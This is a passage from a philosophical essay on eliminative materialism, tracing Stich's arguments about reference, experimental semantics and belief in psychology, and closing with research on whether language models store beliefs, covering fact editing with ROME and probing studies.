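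A causal-historical theory can also allow for words that refer to nothing. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet, soon known as Vulcan, was causing a small irregularity in Mercury's orbit. No such planet exists, and Einstein later explained the irregularity with his theory of gravity. If "Vulcan" had referred to whatever causes the irregularity, astronomers would have to say that Vulcan exists but isn't a planet. They say instead that it doesn't exist, so the description "planet" must have helped determine what the name could refer to.

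The same choice arises for Jones, the genius in Sellars's story. Thoughts almost certainly exist if he introduced the word "thought" for whatever inner states make people behave intelligently, but they may not if he introduced it for inner episodes that resemble speech. There is no known occasion when real people introduced the word "belief", so nobody can settle the matter by finding out what they had in mind. Lycan's theory therefore leaves open how much of folk psychology has to be true, just as the description theory does.

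### Where judgements about reference give out

In 1990 Stich and his co-authors had suggested that the right theory of reference must be less strict than the simple description theory and stricter than Lycan's. Stich began to look for one, and found that such theories were easy to invent. What he could not see was how to tell which of them was right. This led him to the following argument:

1. A theory of reference describes the unspoken theory that guides people's judgements about what words refer to.
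2. This unspoken theory gives no answer for terms that belong to seriously mistaken theories.
3. So if folk psychology is seriously mistaken, there is no answer to the question of whether "believes that p" refers to anything.
4. So in that case "There are no beliefs" is neither true nor false.

Stich bases step 1 on how philosophers work. They test a theory of reference by checking whether it fits their intuitions about people like Jonah, much as linguists test a grammar by asking speakers which sentences sound right. If both methods work because people have internalised rules that they can't state, then a theory of reference is part of psychology.

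Stich offers a test for step 2. We take a theory that seems largely correct and choose one of its main terms. We then imagine that scientists have to correct the theory one claim at a time, and ask after each correction whether the term, as people used it in the old theory, still refers to anything.

Genes make a good example. In a simple version of Mendel's theory, a gene is a separate particle that passes unchanged from parent to offspring and determines a trait, such as the colour of a pea plant's flowers. Here are five corrections:

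1. Genes sometimes change on the way from parent to offspring.
2. They are not separate particles but stretches of a long molecule.
3. Most traits depend on many genes and also on the environment.
4. Parents do not pass genes on, and every embryo makes its own from scratch.
5. Genes have no effect on traits, and are a by-product of whatever does affect them.

Corrections 1 to 3 are true, and biologists who accepted them continued to say that genes exist. Corrections 4 and 5 are imaginary, and once they are added, some people may insist that genes still exist, others may deny it, and many will not know what to say. Stich reports that most people who try the test often lose any clear intuition once they imagine that the theory is seriously mistaken.

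Step 2 is an empirical claim, and Stich wrote that a persuasive defence of it would need more space than he had and, "to be honest", more data. In 1992 he pointed to some indirect support. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues had found that people do not seem to sort things into everyday categories by strict definitions. They may instead compare each thing with a typical example, which is why an emu counts as a bird although it neither flies nor sings. If the everyday concept of reference works this way, it is not surprising that people are unsure about cases that resemble no typical example. But Stich was extrapolating from other concepts, because nobody had studied the relevant ones systematically.

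He also tried to collect his own data, and described the attempt in 1996. As Cohnitz recounts, Stich told people what Democritus had said about atoms, or Mendel about genes, and what modern scientists say. He then asked whether Democritus or Mendel had been referring to the same things as the modern scientists. In about a hundred responses, he found so little agreement that he dropped the project.

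These results don't establish step 2. People who disagree may each have a definite opinion, in which case "There are no beliefs" could be true as some people use the words and false as others do. The question was also different from the one at issue in step 2. Someone might think that Democritus, whose atoms had no parts, was not referring to what physicists now call atoms, but have no view about whether he was referring to anything else.

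### Demons, planets and grammar

The test shows that some cases are unclear, but not that terms from seriously mistaken theories generally lack a definite reference. Demonology was deeply mistaken, yet most people readily say that there are no demons. Ramsey gives this reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, along with the examples of black bile and *élan vital*, a supposed vital force. He argues that eliminativists don't need an agreed theory of reference, only the assumption that some terms have turned out to refer to nothing, although people once thought otherwise. Stich can't easily deny this, since he explains eliminativism in his 1991 paper by comparing beliefs with witches, phlogiston and caloric.

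Ramsey also objects to the method. If conflicting intuitions and theories were enough reason to give up the distinction between terms that refer and terms that don't, philosophers would have to give up many other distinctions, since they also disagree about what makes something a cause, a person or a wrong action.

Ramsey's reply is a good one to anyone who wants to abandon the distinction altogether, but it does not settle the case of belief. Being able to tell a healthy adult from a stone does not help a doctor decide whether a patient in a permanent coma is still a person, and belief may be a similarly unclear case. The reply shows that eliminativism could be true, which is more than Stich allowed, but it does not show that eliminativism would be true if folk psychology were seriously mistaken.

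Much depends on how mistaken folk psychology is. If people were like Egan's robot, which Martians move by remote control, they would fairly clearly have no beliefs. If people store what they know as Network A does, the case is more like the middle of the test with genes, and Stich may well be right that there is no answer to whether they have beliefs.

The inference from step 2 to step 3 is also weak. On the usual view in linguistics, a sentence is grammatical in a dialect because it fits the speakers' internal rules. Where those rules don't settle whether a sentence is grammatical, there is no further fact to discover. Everyday physics is different, because many people's expectations about moving objects are wrong. Stich later drew this contrast himself and saw that judgements about reference might be like either. If they are like everyday physics, people could be unsure whether "belief"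 refers to anything even though there is a fact about it.

By 1992 Stich had an answer to this. He thought that scientists investigating reference would probably find several relations between words and things, each useful for a different purpose in linguistics, psychology or some other field. "There are no beliefs" would be true on some accounts of reference and false on others, so anyone who asserted it would have to specify an account. Stich added that nobody could then expect Fodor's intellectual catastrophe to follow from eliminativism on every account. This differs from his 1991 conclusion, because a sentence with several meanings can be definitely true or false on each of them.

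Pinder suggests choosing a meaning on purpose. Until 2006 astronomers had no agreed definition of a planet, only nine standard examples. The International Astronomical Union then adopted a precise definition, which requires, among other things, that a planet has cleared its orbit of debris, and Pluto did not qualify. Pinder proposes reading Churchland as offering a similarly precise concept of belief, which theorists would define by the laws of folk psychology. They could simply stipulate that it refers to whatever comes close enough to fitting those laws. (He was answering a later objection by Stich and others, about differences between cultures, but the proposal would help here too.)

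If nothing came close enough, there would be no beliefs in Pinder's precise sense. But a follower of Dennett could define an equally precise concept of belief by how well people's behaviour can be predicted, and people would obviously have beliefs in that sense. Astronomers could choose the definition of "planet" that was most useful to them, but choosing a useful definition doesn't seem to be a way for theorists to settle whether Lincoln wanted to abolish slavery.

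### Why it might not matter what "belief" refers to

In his other argument, Stich grants that people's judgements about reference settle what a term refers to, and that "believes that p" refers to nothing. He then asks why anyone should care.

Stich thought causal-historical theories were the best accounts of reference available, but he noticed that the causal chains vary widely. He uses "Rebecca" for his daughter, whom he knows personally. People have used "water" for a substance they see and drink every day. Physicists introduced "quark" as part of a theory, and nobody has ever seen a quark. He found nothing important that these chains have in common, except that people intuitively count them all as ways of referring.

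One could easily assemble a slightly different collection of chains. Stich calls the resulting relation REFERENCE*, the next variation REFERENCE**, and so on. Suppose, for example, that reference* is like reference, except that a term from a mistaken theory always refers* to whatever real things did most to make people accept the theory. "Believes that the bank is shut" might then refer* to thousands of people even if it refers to nobody. In Stich's view, reference is set apart from reference* only because common sense happens to favour it. He concluded that it would be "quixotic" to investigate whether the terms of folk psychology really refer.

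The philosophers John Searle and Christopher Gauker convinced Stich that something was wrong with this argument, and he had given it up by 1996. As Cohnitz explains, the argument would apply just as well to black holes. Whether black holes exist is an important question, and an astronomer who wants to answer it would not lose interest on hearing that "black hole" refers* to something either way.

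The objection does not show where the argument goes wrong. One doubtful assumption is that a question must be unimportant if the meaning of its words depends on a historical accident. People measure in metres because of a historical accident, but the driver of a tall lorry still needs to know whether a bridge is less than four metres high. The way people connect words to the world may also be an accident, but a patient in therapy would still have good reason to care whether there are any beliefs to change.

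Cohnitz thinks the point about black holes also counts against the argument from unclear judgements. It has less force there, because that argument concerns only seriously mistaken theories, and physicists have good evidence for their theory of black holes. Stich credits Frank Jackson with the related objection that if the existence of beliefs depended on which theory of reference is correct, so would the existence of Venus and the big bang.

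One can also accept everything Stich says about reference and reject his conclusion about belief, because "There are no beliefs" is not a claim about words. Wolves presumably wanted food long before anyone could speak, and how people now use the word "refer" can't have affected that. Stich could answer that if the word "belief" is too imprecise to cover some cases, so is the sentence "There are no beliefs". That is true, but it has no particular connection to theories of reference. "There is a heap of sand in the yard" can be neither clearly true nor clearly false just because "heap" is vague. So the best part of Stich's case is a simpler claim, that the everyday concept of belief may not determine what to say if folk psychology turns out to be badly, but not absurdly, wrong.

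Ramsey notes that Stich's doubts are as much a problem for most people who think that beliefs exist as they are for eliminativists, since finding that "believes" refers to something would matter as little as finding that it refers to nothing. Lycan, who expected beliefs to exist even if much of folk psychology is false, also needs a definite answer in the cases where Stich says there is none. Fodor is in a better position, at least against the argument from unclear judgements, because he thought that folk psychology was broadly right and Stich's doubts concern only seriously mistaken theories. Eliminativists have the hardest task, because they have to show that folk psychology is wrong enough for beliefs to be as clearly unreal as demons, and not just wrong enough to leave people unsure what to say.

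## Stich gives up appeals to reference and accepts belief in psychology, 1994 to 2009

By 1992 Stich doubted that anyone could use a theory of reference to infer from the errors of folk psychology that there are no beliefs. He soon came to think that arguments about what exists should not rely on reference at all. Later he also accepted that psychologists seem to use the category of belief successfully, though in 1983 he had argued that they should not use it. In between, he and Ian Ravenscroft examined the premise, accepted by nearly everyone in the debate, that there is a theory called folk psychology and that it could be false.

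### A theory in the head and a theory in what people say

In the 1994 *Cognition* version of their paper, Stich and Ravenscroft start from people's ability to describe one another's beliefs and desires and use them to explain and predict actions. People also anticipate actions without putting anything into words. For example, when an umpire ejects a star player, baseball fans look straight at the hot-tempered manager. And people readily agree with general claims, such as that someone at a bar who wants to order a beer, and has no stronger conflicting desire, will typically order one.

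"Folk psychology" might mean whatever information in people's heads gives them these abilities. Stich and Ravenscroft call this the internal sense. In the external sense, it means the general claims that people accept when they hear them, or a tidy theory from which those claims follow. Similarly, some linguists treat a grammar as a summary of which sentences speakers find acceptable, while others treat it as a description of rules that speakers have in their heads.

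Folk psychology in the external sense makes claims, so it can be false. But several quite different theories might summarise those claims equally well, and an eliminativist who refuted one would not have refuted the others. People might also predict each other's behaviour by a method unrelated to any of these theories. Their success would then be no evidence for the theories, and the theories' errors would matter less.

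The internal sense carries a bigger risk for eliminativists. In 1968 Fodor had described a skill such as tying shoelaces as the work of a little man in the head who follows a book of instructions. Stich and Ravenscroft add that for some skills the little man might have two books, one of statements and one of instructions for using them. If he has only instructions for predicting people, and no statements, then folk psychology in the internal sense is neither true nor false, just as a bread recipe can be bad but not false. The same holds if the skill depends on a neural network whose stored information nobody can translate into statements in a single well-motivated way. This is awkward for the 1990 argument, because if all human memory worked like Network A, including the part people use to predict each other, there might be no false theory in anyone's head.

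Stich had once thought that the simulation theory would be just as damaging to eliminativism. In 1992 he and Shaun Nichols argued that if the simulation theory is correct, people have no theory of mind that could be false. Ravenscroft persuaded him that this argument was too hasty, because people who simulate still find the claim about the beer obvious, and such claims could all be false. Eliminativists would only have to target folk psychology in the external sense.

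The distinction harms eliminativism less than the talk of recipes suggests. People say that Lincoln wanted to abolish slavery, and that is false if there are no desires, whatever goes on in people's heads. A recipe can also depend on a false assumption, as one that called for a dragon's egg would, and Stich and Ravenscroft allow in a footnote that rules for predicting people might do so too. But eliminativists can't assume that cognitive scientists will find a false theory in the head, and they still have to show why false claims about beliefs would mean that there are no beliefs.

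### The flight to reference

Bishop and Stich (1998) examined that last step in *The Flight to Reference*. They thought philosophers often tried to settle what exists by first settling what a word refers to, and they set out two such arguments with opposite conclusions. Both arguments assume that folk psychology is a theory, that "belief" is one of its terms and, for the sake of argument, that the theory is badly wrong.

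| Step | The eliminativist | Lycan |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of reference | A term refers to whatever has most of the properties its theory describes | A term refers to whatever stands at the start of the right causal chain of use |
| Claim about "belief" | Nothing has most of the properties that folk psychology describes, so "is a belief" refers to nothing | Some inner state that carries information stands at the start of the chain, so "is a belief" refers to it |
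| Linking principle | Something is a belief if and only if "is a belief" refers to it | The same |
| Conclusion | There are no beliefs | There are beliefs |

The linking principle says that something is a pig if and only if "is a pig" refers to it, and the same goes for beliefs. This looks too obvious to need a defence. Bishop and Stich accept it, and say that no relation between words and things could count as reference unless it satisfied the principle. But they think this requirement creates a problem for both sides. The eliminativist says that reference consists in having most of the properties a theory describes. Putting that account into the principle gives "Something is a belief if and only if it has most of the properties that folk psychology describes." Lycan would deny this, and the eliminativist has given no argument for it. Putting in Lycan's account gives "Something is a belief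 if and only if it stands at the start of the right causal chain", which an eliminativist would deny. The two relations pick out different things, so at most one can satisfy the principle, and perhaps neither does.

An eliminativist could refuse to treat the principle as part of what reference is. Bishop and Stich reply that the eliminativist may then call any relation "reference", but needs a separate argument that the principle holds for that relation. They knew of nobody who had tried to give one.

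A deflationary account of reference supplies the linking principle without further argument, because it holds that there is nothing more to know about reference than this principle and its counterparts for other words. But it provides no way to find out whether "is a belief" refers to anything except by first finding out whether there are beliefs, so using it to argue about whether beliefs exist would be circular.

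Philip Kitcher, whose defence of past scientific theories Bishop and Stich also criticised, suggested to them that scientists reason in the same way. In the 1840s Le Verrier inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that an unseen planet existed, and then worked out where it was and how it would look. The Berlin astronomer Johann Galle found Neptune on the evening of the day he received Le Verrier's letter. Bishop and Stich answered that every step of Le Verrier's reasoning relied on extremely well-confirmed theories, and that no such theory supports the step from a claim about reference to a claim about what exists. Le Verrier later predicted another planet, Vulcan, which does not exist, so even reasoning this well supported can fail.

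Cohnitz thinks there is no such gap. Anyone who accepts the description theory for English must accept it for their own word "belief". When they say "There are beliefs", they mean that something fits the description well enough, which is also what it takes for "is a belief" to refer. So the linking principle follows from the theory, and the same reasoning works for Lycan's theory. The principle appears to fail only when someone applies one theory to the words and the other to the claim about what exists. It really would fail on a theory that lets "Pegasus" refer to a horse that doesn't exist, but neither side in the debate about belief holds such a theory.

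Cohnitz seems right that nobody who has established a theory of reference needs an extra premise, but establishing one is the hard part. He expects theories of reference to be testable on other words, since two good theories will hardly ever differ about "belief" alone. Yet the two theories at issue agree about sheep and unicorns, so the useful tests are words from badly mistaken theories, and Stich's survey about Democritus and Mendel had found little agreement about those words.

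Cohnitz also doubts that Lycan ever gave the argument in the table. He reads Lycan as believing on other grounds that people have inner states that carry information, and that these are what people have been talking about all along. The theory of reference alone could not show this. Suppose an astronomer posits a new star to explain odd data that in fact came from a faulty instrument. The star's name does not refer to the fault. So a sensible causal-historical theory leaves open whether there is anything suitable at the start of the causal chain, just as a sensible description theory leaves open whether anything fits the description well enough. Each side needs more facts about people to draw its conclusion.

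Even with the facts, the question of whether beliefs exist may have no answer. Cohnitz borrows David Papineau's division of a theory's claims into those that definitely help to define a term, those that perhaps do, and those that don't. Suppose the meaning of "belief" definitely includes carrying information and guiding action, but only perhaps includes being stored separately. If human memory worked like Network A, people would have states that met the definite requirements but not the doubtful one. An eliminativist who then denied that beliefs exist would be choosing a stricter meaning for the word, and Cohnitz objects to presenting that choice as a deduction from a theory of reference. This is the most useful diagnosis of the 1990 argument because it explains why people who agree about the network can still disagree about belief.

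### Deciding what exists without a theory of reference

Stich had first made the point about the missing step in *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996), where he announced that his argument for eliminativism no longer convinced him. Instead of appealing to reference, he suggested looking at how people reasonably decide whether to keep or drop an entity when the theory about it changes. If such decisions follow general principles, philosophers could apply those principles to belief. But he was not confident that any principles could settle the hard cases. When they don't, he thought, the outcome may depend on social factors, such as which scientists have the most influence.

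This is plausible as a description of how scientists come to talk. Two groups of scientists could agree on every detail of how people store what they know, and one group might keep using the word "belief" while the other dropped it. But it is hard to accept that their choice would settle whether Lincoln wanted to abolish slavery. If the two groups agree about everything else, it is more natural to conclude that they disagree about very little. Jackson's objection that the existence of Venus cannot depend on a theory of reference applies here too, since Venus's existence cannot depend on the influence of particular astronomers either.

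### Gödel and Schmidt in New Jersey and Hong Kong

Stich then returned to reference by testing whether people agree about it. Philosophers had largely accepted Kripke's arguments against the description theory because they shared his reactions to a few imaginary cases. In *Semantics, cross-cultural style* (2004), Machery, Mallon and colleagues, including Stich, suspected that these reactions were not universal. They predicted that Westerners would be more likely than East Asians to give answers that fit the causal-historical theory, because Richard Nisbett and other psychologists had found that Westerners tend to classify things more by causes and East Asians more by similarity.

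They gave four short stories in English to students at Rutgers University in New Jersey and at the University of Hong Kong, where teaching is in English. After exclusions, 31 Western and 41 Chinese participants remained. Two of the stories followed Kripke's case of Gödel. In one, John has heard only that Kurt Gödel proved an important theorem about arithmetic. A man called Schmidt actually proved it, and Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. The question is whether John, when he says "Gödel", is talking about the man who proved the theorem or the man who took the credit. On the description theory, he is talking about Schmidt, who fits what John believes. On the causal-historical theory, he is talking about Gödel, because the name came down to John from people who used it for Gödel.

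The other two stories followed the case of Jonah, in which the description fits nobody. One story of each type used names that were familiar to the Chinese students. Participants scored a point for each causal-historical answer, so they could score up to 2 on each pair of stories. These were the average scores:

| Stories | Western participants | Chinese participants |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 1.13 | 0.63 |
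| Jonah | 1.23 | 1.32 |

About 57% of the Western answers to the Gödel stories were causal-historical, compared with about 32% of the Chinese answers. This difference was statistically significant, and a smaller pilot study with different Gödel stories had found a larger one, with averages of 1.42 and 0.65. On the Jonah stories, the two groups did not differ significantly. Machery and colleagues suggested that these stories may have been too long and complicated, or that both groups may have been reluctant to interpret a speaker as talking about nobody.

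They also acknowledged that the two groups might have understood the question differently. "Who is John talking about?" can mean "Whom does John have in mind?" or "Whom does the name stand for in his language?", and several critics thought this ambiguity could explain the results. Lam (2010), in *Are Cantonese-speakers really descriptivists?*, used new stories, translated into Cantonese for Cantonese speakers. He did not find the difference Machery and colleagues had reported, and suggested that their result might reflect how well the participants knew English. *Individual and Cross-Cultural Differences in Semantic Intuitions* notes that many critics remained unconvinced despite various replications of the original result. It also reports new experiments that controlled for several of the suspected flaws and still found differences between cultures and within them. By 2016 Pinder judged the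 evidence for cultural variation to be "reasonably robust", though philosophers still disagreed about what it meant for their methods.

### The attack on arguments from reference

In *Against Arguments from Reference*, the same four philosophers (Mallon, Machery and colleagues, 2009) use these results to argue that philosophers should stop drawing conclusions about what exists from theories of reference. The argument against belief is one of their main examples. They set aside Bishop and Stich's complaint that such arguments are missing a step, and claim that the arguments fail even if someone can supply it.

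They start from the variation within each group. In one story, as many as 45% of the Americans gave the answer that fits the description theory, and in some stories over 30% of the Chinese participants gave the causal-historical one. If philosophers choose a theory of reference by how well it matches people's judgements, it is unclear whose judgements should count. They could instead choose a theory for its consequences, such as letting them say that beliefs exist, but then they could not use the theory as independent evidence that beliefs exist.

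Perhaps each person's judgements determine what that person's own words refer to. Suppose Ann's judgements fit the description theory, Ben's fit the causal-historical theory, and folk psychology is badly wrong. Ann can then truly say "There are no beliefs" while Ben truly says "There are beliefs". Their statements would be compatible, just as a woman in New York can truly say "It's noon" while a man in Paris truly says it isn't. Mallon and colleagues point out that nobody has tested which group they themselves belong to, and that a full test would need a great many cases. So Churchland and Fodor might never have disagreed about belief, without either of them knowing it. Mallon and colleagues find this absurd and conclude that philosophers should give up arguments from reference.

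The conclusion is surprising, but people do sometimes use a word differently without noticing. Cohnitz suggests an ordinary remedy, which is for Ann and Ben to replace the ambiguous sentence with a longer one, such as "Nothing has the causal roles that folk psychology gives to beliefs." Both would understand this the same way and could then argue about whether it is true. Most of the debate since 1981 has been about claims of that kind anyway.

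Cohnitz also objects that the experiments tested people's names, whereas "belief" is supposed to be a term in a theory. The case of belief is also much more like Jonah's than like Gödel's. In the Gödel stories, the description fits somebody else. If folk psychology is badly wrong, its description of belief fits nothing, and the question is whether the word refers to something anyway. On the stories most like this, the two groups gave similar answers, and more than 60% of the answers in each group were causal-historical. That is mildly encouraging for Lycan, though people may just have been reluctant to say that a speaker was talking about nobody. Cohnitz noticed that *Against Arguments from Reference* describes the Gödel results but not the Jonah ones.

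Frank Jackson had already answered part of the attack in a 1998 book that Cohnitz quotes. Jackson wrote that he was in favour of opinion polls about imaginary cases "when it is necessary", and that philosophers who try out a case on a class of students are already doing some fieldwork. On this view, philosophers could investigate variation in people's judgements and keep asking about cases. Jackson and some other philosophers also accept Kripke's judgement about Gödel but still defend a version of the description theory. They can do this by including a word's history in the description. John may think of Gödel partly as "the man people have been calling 'Gödel'", a description that Schmidt does not fit. If people think of belief partly as "whatever it is in people that makes them act as they do", beliefs could exist under a description theory even if folk psychology were wrong about a great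 deal. The two theories of reference would then differ much less about belief than the table of arguments suggests.

Pinder thinks replies like these do little to help Churchland, because his conclusion is about human psychology and should not depend on how students in two cities answer questions about Gödel. Pinder proposes instead to stipulate a precise concept of belief, as astronomers did for planets. *The explication defence of arguments from reference* (2017) applies the same strategy to an argument that races are biologically real. Following the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, Pinder holds that the new concept should be precise, similar enough to the old one, and fruitful. The requirement of fruitfulness counts against Churchland. If nothing fits a strict concept of belief, nobody can use it to explain what anyone does, whereas a looser concept may already be useful in psychology.

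### Egan's question

Stich and Frances Egan also discussed whether psychologists need the concept of belief. In 1983 Stich had argued that scientists should not classify mental states by content, because everyday judgements of content are vague, depend on the conversation and compare other people with the speaker. By 1996 he thought the jury was "still out", but he hadn't explained why. In a chapter for *Stich and His Critics*, a 2009 collection, Egan asked him whether content has a role in scientific psychology.

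Egan accepted Stich's account of everyday content but held that computational psychologists still need content to explain why a series of computations amounts to seeing. In his reply, Stich called her account of computational psychology "vastly more sophisticated" than the one in his book, but he thought the content it involved might not be the everyday kind. He drew on Robert Cummins, who had argued in 1989 that computational psychologists and ordinary people use different notions of representation.

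The case of Mrs. T, who forgot nearly everything connected with McKinley's assassination, shows the difference. On Egan's account, the content of a state in the visual system depends on which feature of the surroundings it tracks. A state that tracked the edge of a table before Mrs. T's illness would still track it afterwards, so its content would be the same. If Stich was right about everyday content, her belief about McKinley changed as her other memories disappeared. Computational psychologists could therefore need one kind of content and not the other.

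Egan had also pointed out that other psychologists talk about ordinary beliefs and desires, citing attribution theory and research on what infants expect of moving objects. Stich thought these were poor examples, since attribution theory was no longer flourishing and it was controversial whether infants have beliefs about objects, but he offered better ones. One was research on the rules of thumb by which people form beliefs and preferences, often with surprising errors. Another was research on how children come to understand other minds and why autistic children find this difficult, which he described as "up to its ears in talk of beliefs and desires". Much of this work did not exist when he wrote his 1983 book, and he had known little about the rest. He had assumed, "rather naïvely", that all serious psychology would gradually become computational, and he now saw no reason to expect that.

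So Stich's answer to Egan was yes, even for everyday content. But he noted that computational psychologists had seemed to use the everyday notion until Cummins looked closely, and that psychologists who study children might also only seem to use it. He thought this unlikely, but hardly any philosophers had examined how explanations in these fields work, so he recommended hedging.

He was also puzzled that the psychologists manage well with everyday content, which should be a poor tool for science if it has the faults he described in 1983. People attribute the same belief to Einstein, to someone with brain damage and to a dog, although the three may have very little in common. Stich hoped for help from Peter Godfrey-Smith, who had suggested that talk of inner representations works like a scientific model, a simplified structure that researchers compare with the real thing without expecting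 an exact match.

The design of the experiments may explain part of the success. In a standard test, a child watches a doll put a marble in a basket and leave the room. Another doll moves the marble to a box, and the experimenter asks where the first doll will look for it. Most three-year-olds say the box, and most five-year-olds say the basket. The psychologist has to distinguish only two possible beliefs, that the marble is in the basket and that it is in the box. Everyone involved knows enough about marbles, baskets and boxes that differences in their other beliefs don't matter. Stich's problems arose with Mrs. T, people with severe mental illness and Fido, who all differ greatly from the people describing them. If this explanation is right, psychologists should run into these problems mainly when they study such people and animals, as in the controversy about what infants believe.

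Stich's answer removes one of the main supports for eliminativism, Churchland's expectation that a mature science would leave belief out. If several successful sciences explain what people do by citing their beliefs, we have the same sort of reason to think that beliefs exist as chemists have to think that molecules do. If, as the caveat allows, psychologists use "belief" in a somewhat different sense, the change might still be conservative, as it was with light.

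### Dropping a category while keeping its members

Someone who accepts that beliefs exist can still argue for kind dissolution, which means dropping the category from science. Griffiths argued for this in the case of emotion, and Edouard Machery, who led the experiments on Gödel, did so for concepts in *Doing without Concepts* (2009). Machery argued that psychologists use the word "concept" for several different things, including a summary of what dogs are typically like, memories of particular dogs, and a small theory of what makes something a dog. One person may have all of these and use them in different tasks. Machery thought they have so little in common that psychologists would do better to study them separately and stop talking about concepts.

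Machery calls this eliminativism, but Ramsey objects that it is almost the reverse, because the complaint is that too many different things count as concepts, not that nothing does. In 1863 the chemist Alexis Damour showed that "jade" covers two different minerals, which geologists now usually call jadeite and nephrite, but nobody concluded that jade doesn't exist. Ramsey thinks that using one name for both views hides what was distinctive about eliminative materialism and confuses people about what exists. It could also lead people to treat evidence that a category's members vary as evidence that it has no members.

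Belief may well be a varied category. A woman's belief that the bank is shut may be something she has just read, while her belief that no president has been a kangaroo may be only a readiness to agree if someone asks. A rat's knowledge of the way home may be more like a map. Stich gave up his case for kind dissolution because of what psychologists had achieved with the category, without having shown that its members are alike. Belief can be varied and still useful to psychologists, because a category can be useful in one science and useless in another. Weeds, for example, are a useful category for agronomists, who run experiments on how to control them, but not for botanists. Psychologists who study how children understand other people may need the category of belief, even if it doesn't help neuroscientists who study how the children's brains store what they know.

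## Whether language models store beliefs as separate states, 2022 to 2026

Network A, the small network in the 1990 argument, stored what it had learned from sixteen propositions in 73 numbers. A language model is a neural network trained on text to predict and produce language, and it may have many billions of weights. It spreads information over weights that serve many other purposes, as Network A did, but it can also infer one thing from another, which Network A could not. Language models are therefore a much better test of whether networks lack separable, causally active states with content. They are also easier to study than people, because researchers can record every unit's activity, change any weight and rerun the model on the same text.

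In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) places a network's lasting beliefs in its weights and its momentary judgements in the activity of its units. Researchers study the weights by editing them to see whether they can change one fact, and they study the activity by reading it with a trained classifier called a probe.

### Changing one fact

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, it has a list of numbers for every token. Attention adds information from earlier tokens to this list, and feed-forward networks add to it by processing each token separately.

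Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried to find out which components supply a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should lead to "Seattle". They ran the model on each prompt in three ways:

1. They ran it normally and recorded all its activity.
2. They added random noise to the numbers for "Space Needle", which usually made the model lose the answer.
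3. They kept the noise but put back one piece of the recorded activity, to see how much of the answer returned.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the original activity at a single middle layer, for the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this recovery came from the feed-forward networks. Meng and colleagues proposed that these networks work like a look-up table that matches the pattern for a name to a pattern for facts about the thing named.

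To test the idea, they devised a method called ROME, which changes the weights in one layer so that the pattern for "Space Needle" leads to "Paris". The arithmetic is much like that of the four-weight network, whose weights after training were 2, −2, 2, 2. Suppose we want that network to classify "Dogs have fur", with the code 1, 1, 1, 1, as false, so that its total is −4 instead of 4. Subtracting the code from the weights once lowers the total by 4, so we subtract it twice, which leaves the weights 0, −4, 0, 0. The other three propositions keep their old totals because their codes do not overlap with this one. But an overlapping proposition with the code 1, 1, 1, −1 would go from 0 to −4. Patterns in a real model overlap a great deal, so ROME estimates the usual overlaps from Wikipedia text and makes the change that should disturb other items least.

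Meng and colleagues tested such edits on 7,500 false statements. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in almost every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary retraining on the same statements reduced this to 40.4%. In one example, they changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The model then wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, but it still described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer.

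This is much more separation than the comparison of Networks A and B suggested. However, the edits work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues found that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. Chalmers describes a similar case in which researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed that the tower was in Rome would normally accept that sentence too. The edit seems to have changed what the model produces in response to the tower's name, which is only part of what a belief about the tower would do.

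Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, also found almost no relation between the layers where Meng's tracing method seemed to find a fact and the layers where ROME could change it. If an edit replaces a stored fact, it should work best where the model stores that fact. They tested 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly. At the layer that ROME normally edits, the correlation between the tracing results and the success of the edits was −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. ROME worked well at nearly every layer they tried, including layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact.

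ROME may add something that overrides the old fact rather than replacing it. If so, a successful edit shows that researchers can add a separate item to a network with distributed storage, but not that the original fact was a separate item, as propositional modularity requires.

### Reading a model's activity

To build a probe for cats, researchers run a model on many sentences, some of them about cats, and record the numbers at one layer. They then train a classifier on those numbers to identify the sentences about cats. The classifier is usually a weighted sum of the numbers, with a threshold. If it also sorts new sentences correctly, the numbers at that layer contain information about whether a sentence is about cats.

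Researchers have also used probes to look for propositions. Chalmers describes a 2023 experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained probes that could tell from its activity whether, for example, there was a black tile on e4. To test whether the network used this information, the researchers changed the activity from the pattern for a black tile to the pattern for a white one. The network then made moves that suited a board with a white tile on e4. This is good evidence for a state that has content, affects behaviour and can change while most of the board stays the same. But the state lasts only while the network is processing that position, so it can't be a lasting belief.

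Other researchers hoped to find a general sign of truth. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on the activity that true and false statements produce in a model. Without labelling statements as true or false, Collin Burns and colleagues looked for a quantity that, like a probability, is high for a statement when it is low for the statement's negation. If either method worked, a probe might reveal what a model "believes" even when its output is false.

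The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested both methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024) and found that they failed in basic ways. Probes that did well on simple statements did badly on the same statements with "not" added. Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that negating a sentence can switch properties other than truth. If most people accept a statement, for example, they will usually reject its negation, so a probe could be detecting popular opinion. They thought that whether language models have beliefs was still an open empirical question, because keeping track of what is true might help a model predict text.

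In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four conditions that an internal state should meet, at least to some degree, before anyone calls it a belief:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about matters on which the model has good information.
- **Coherence:** it fits together logically, so that it does not mark both a statement and its negation as true.
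- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way for different subjects, such as geography and chemistry.
- **Use:** the model's output depends on it.

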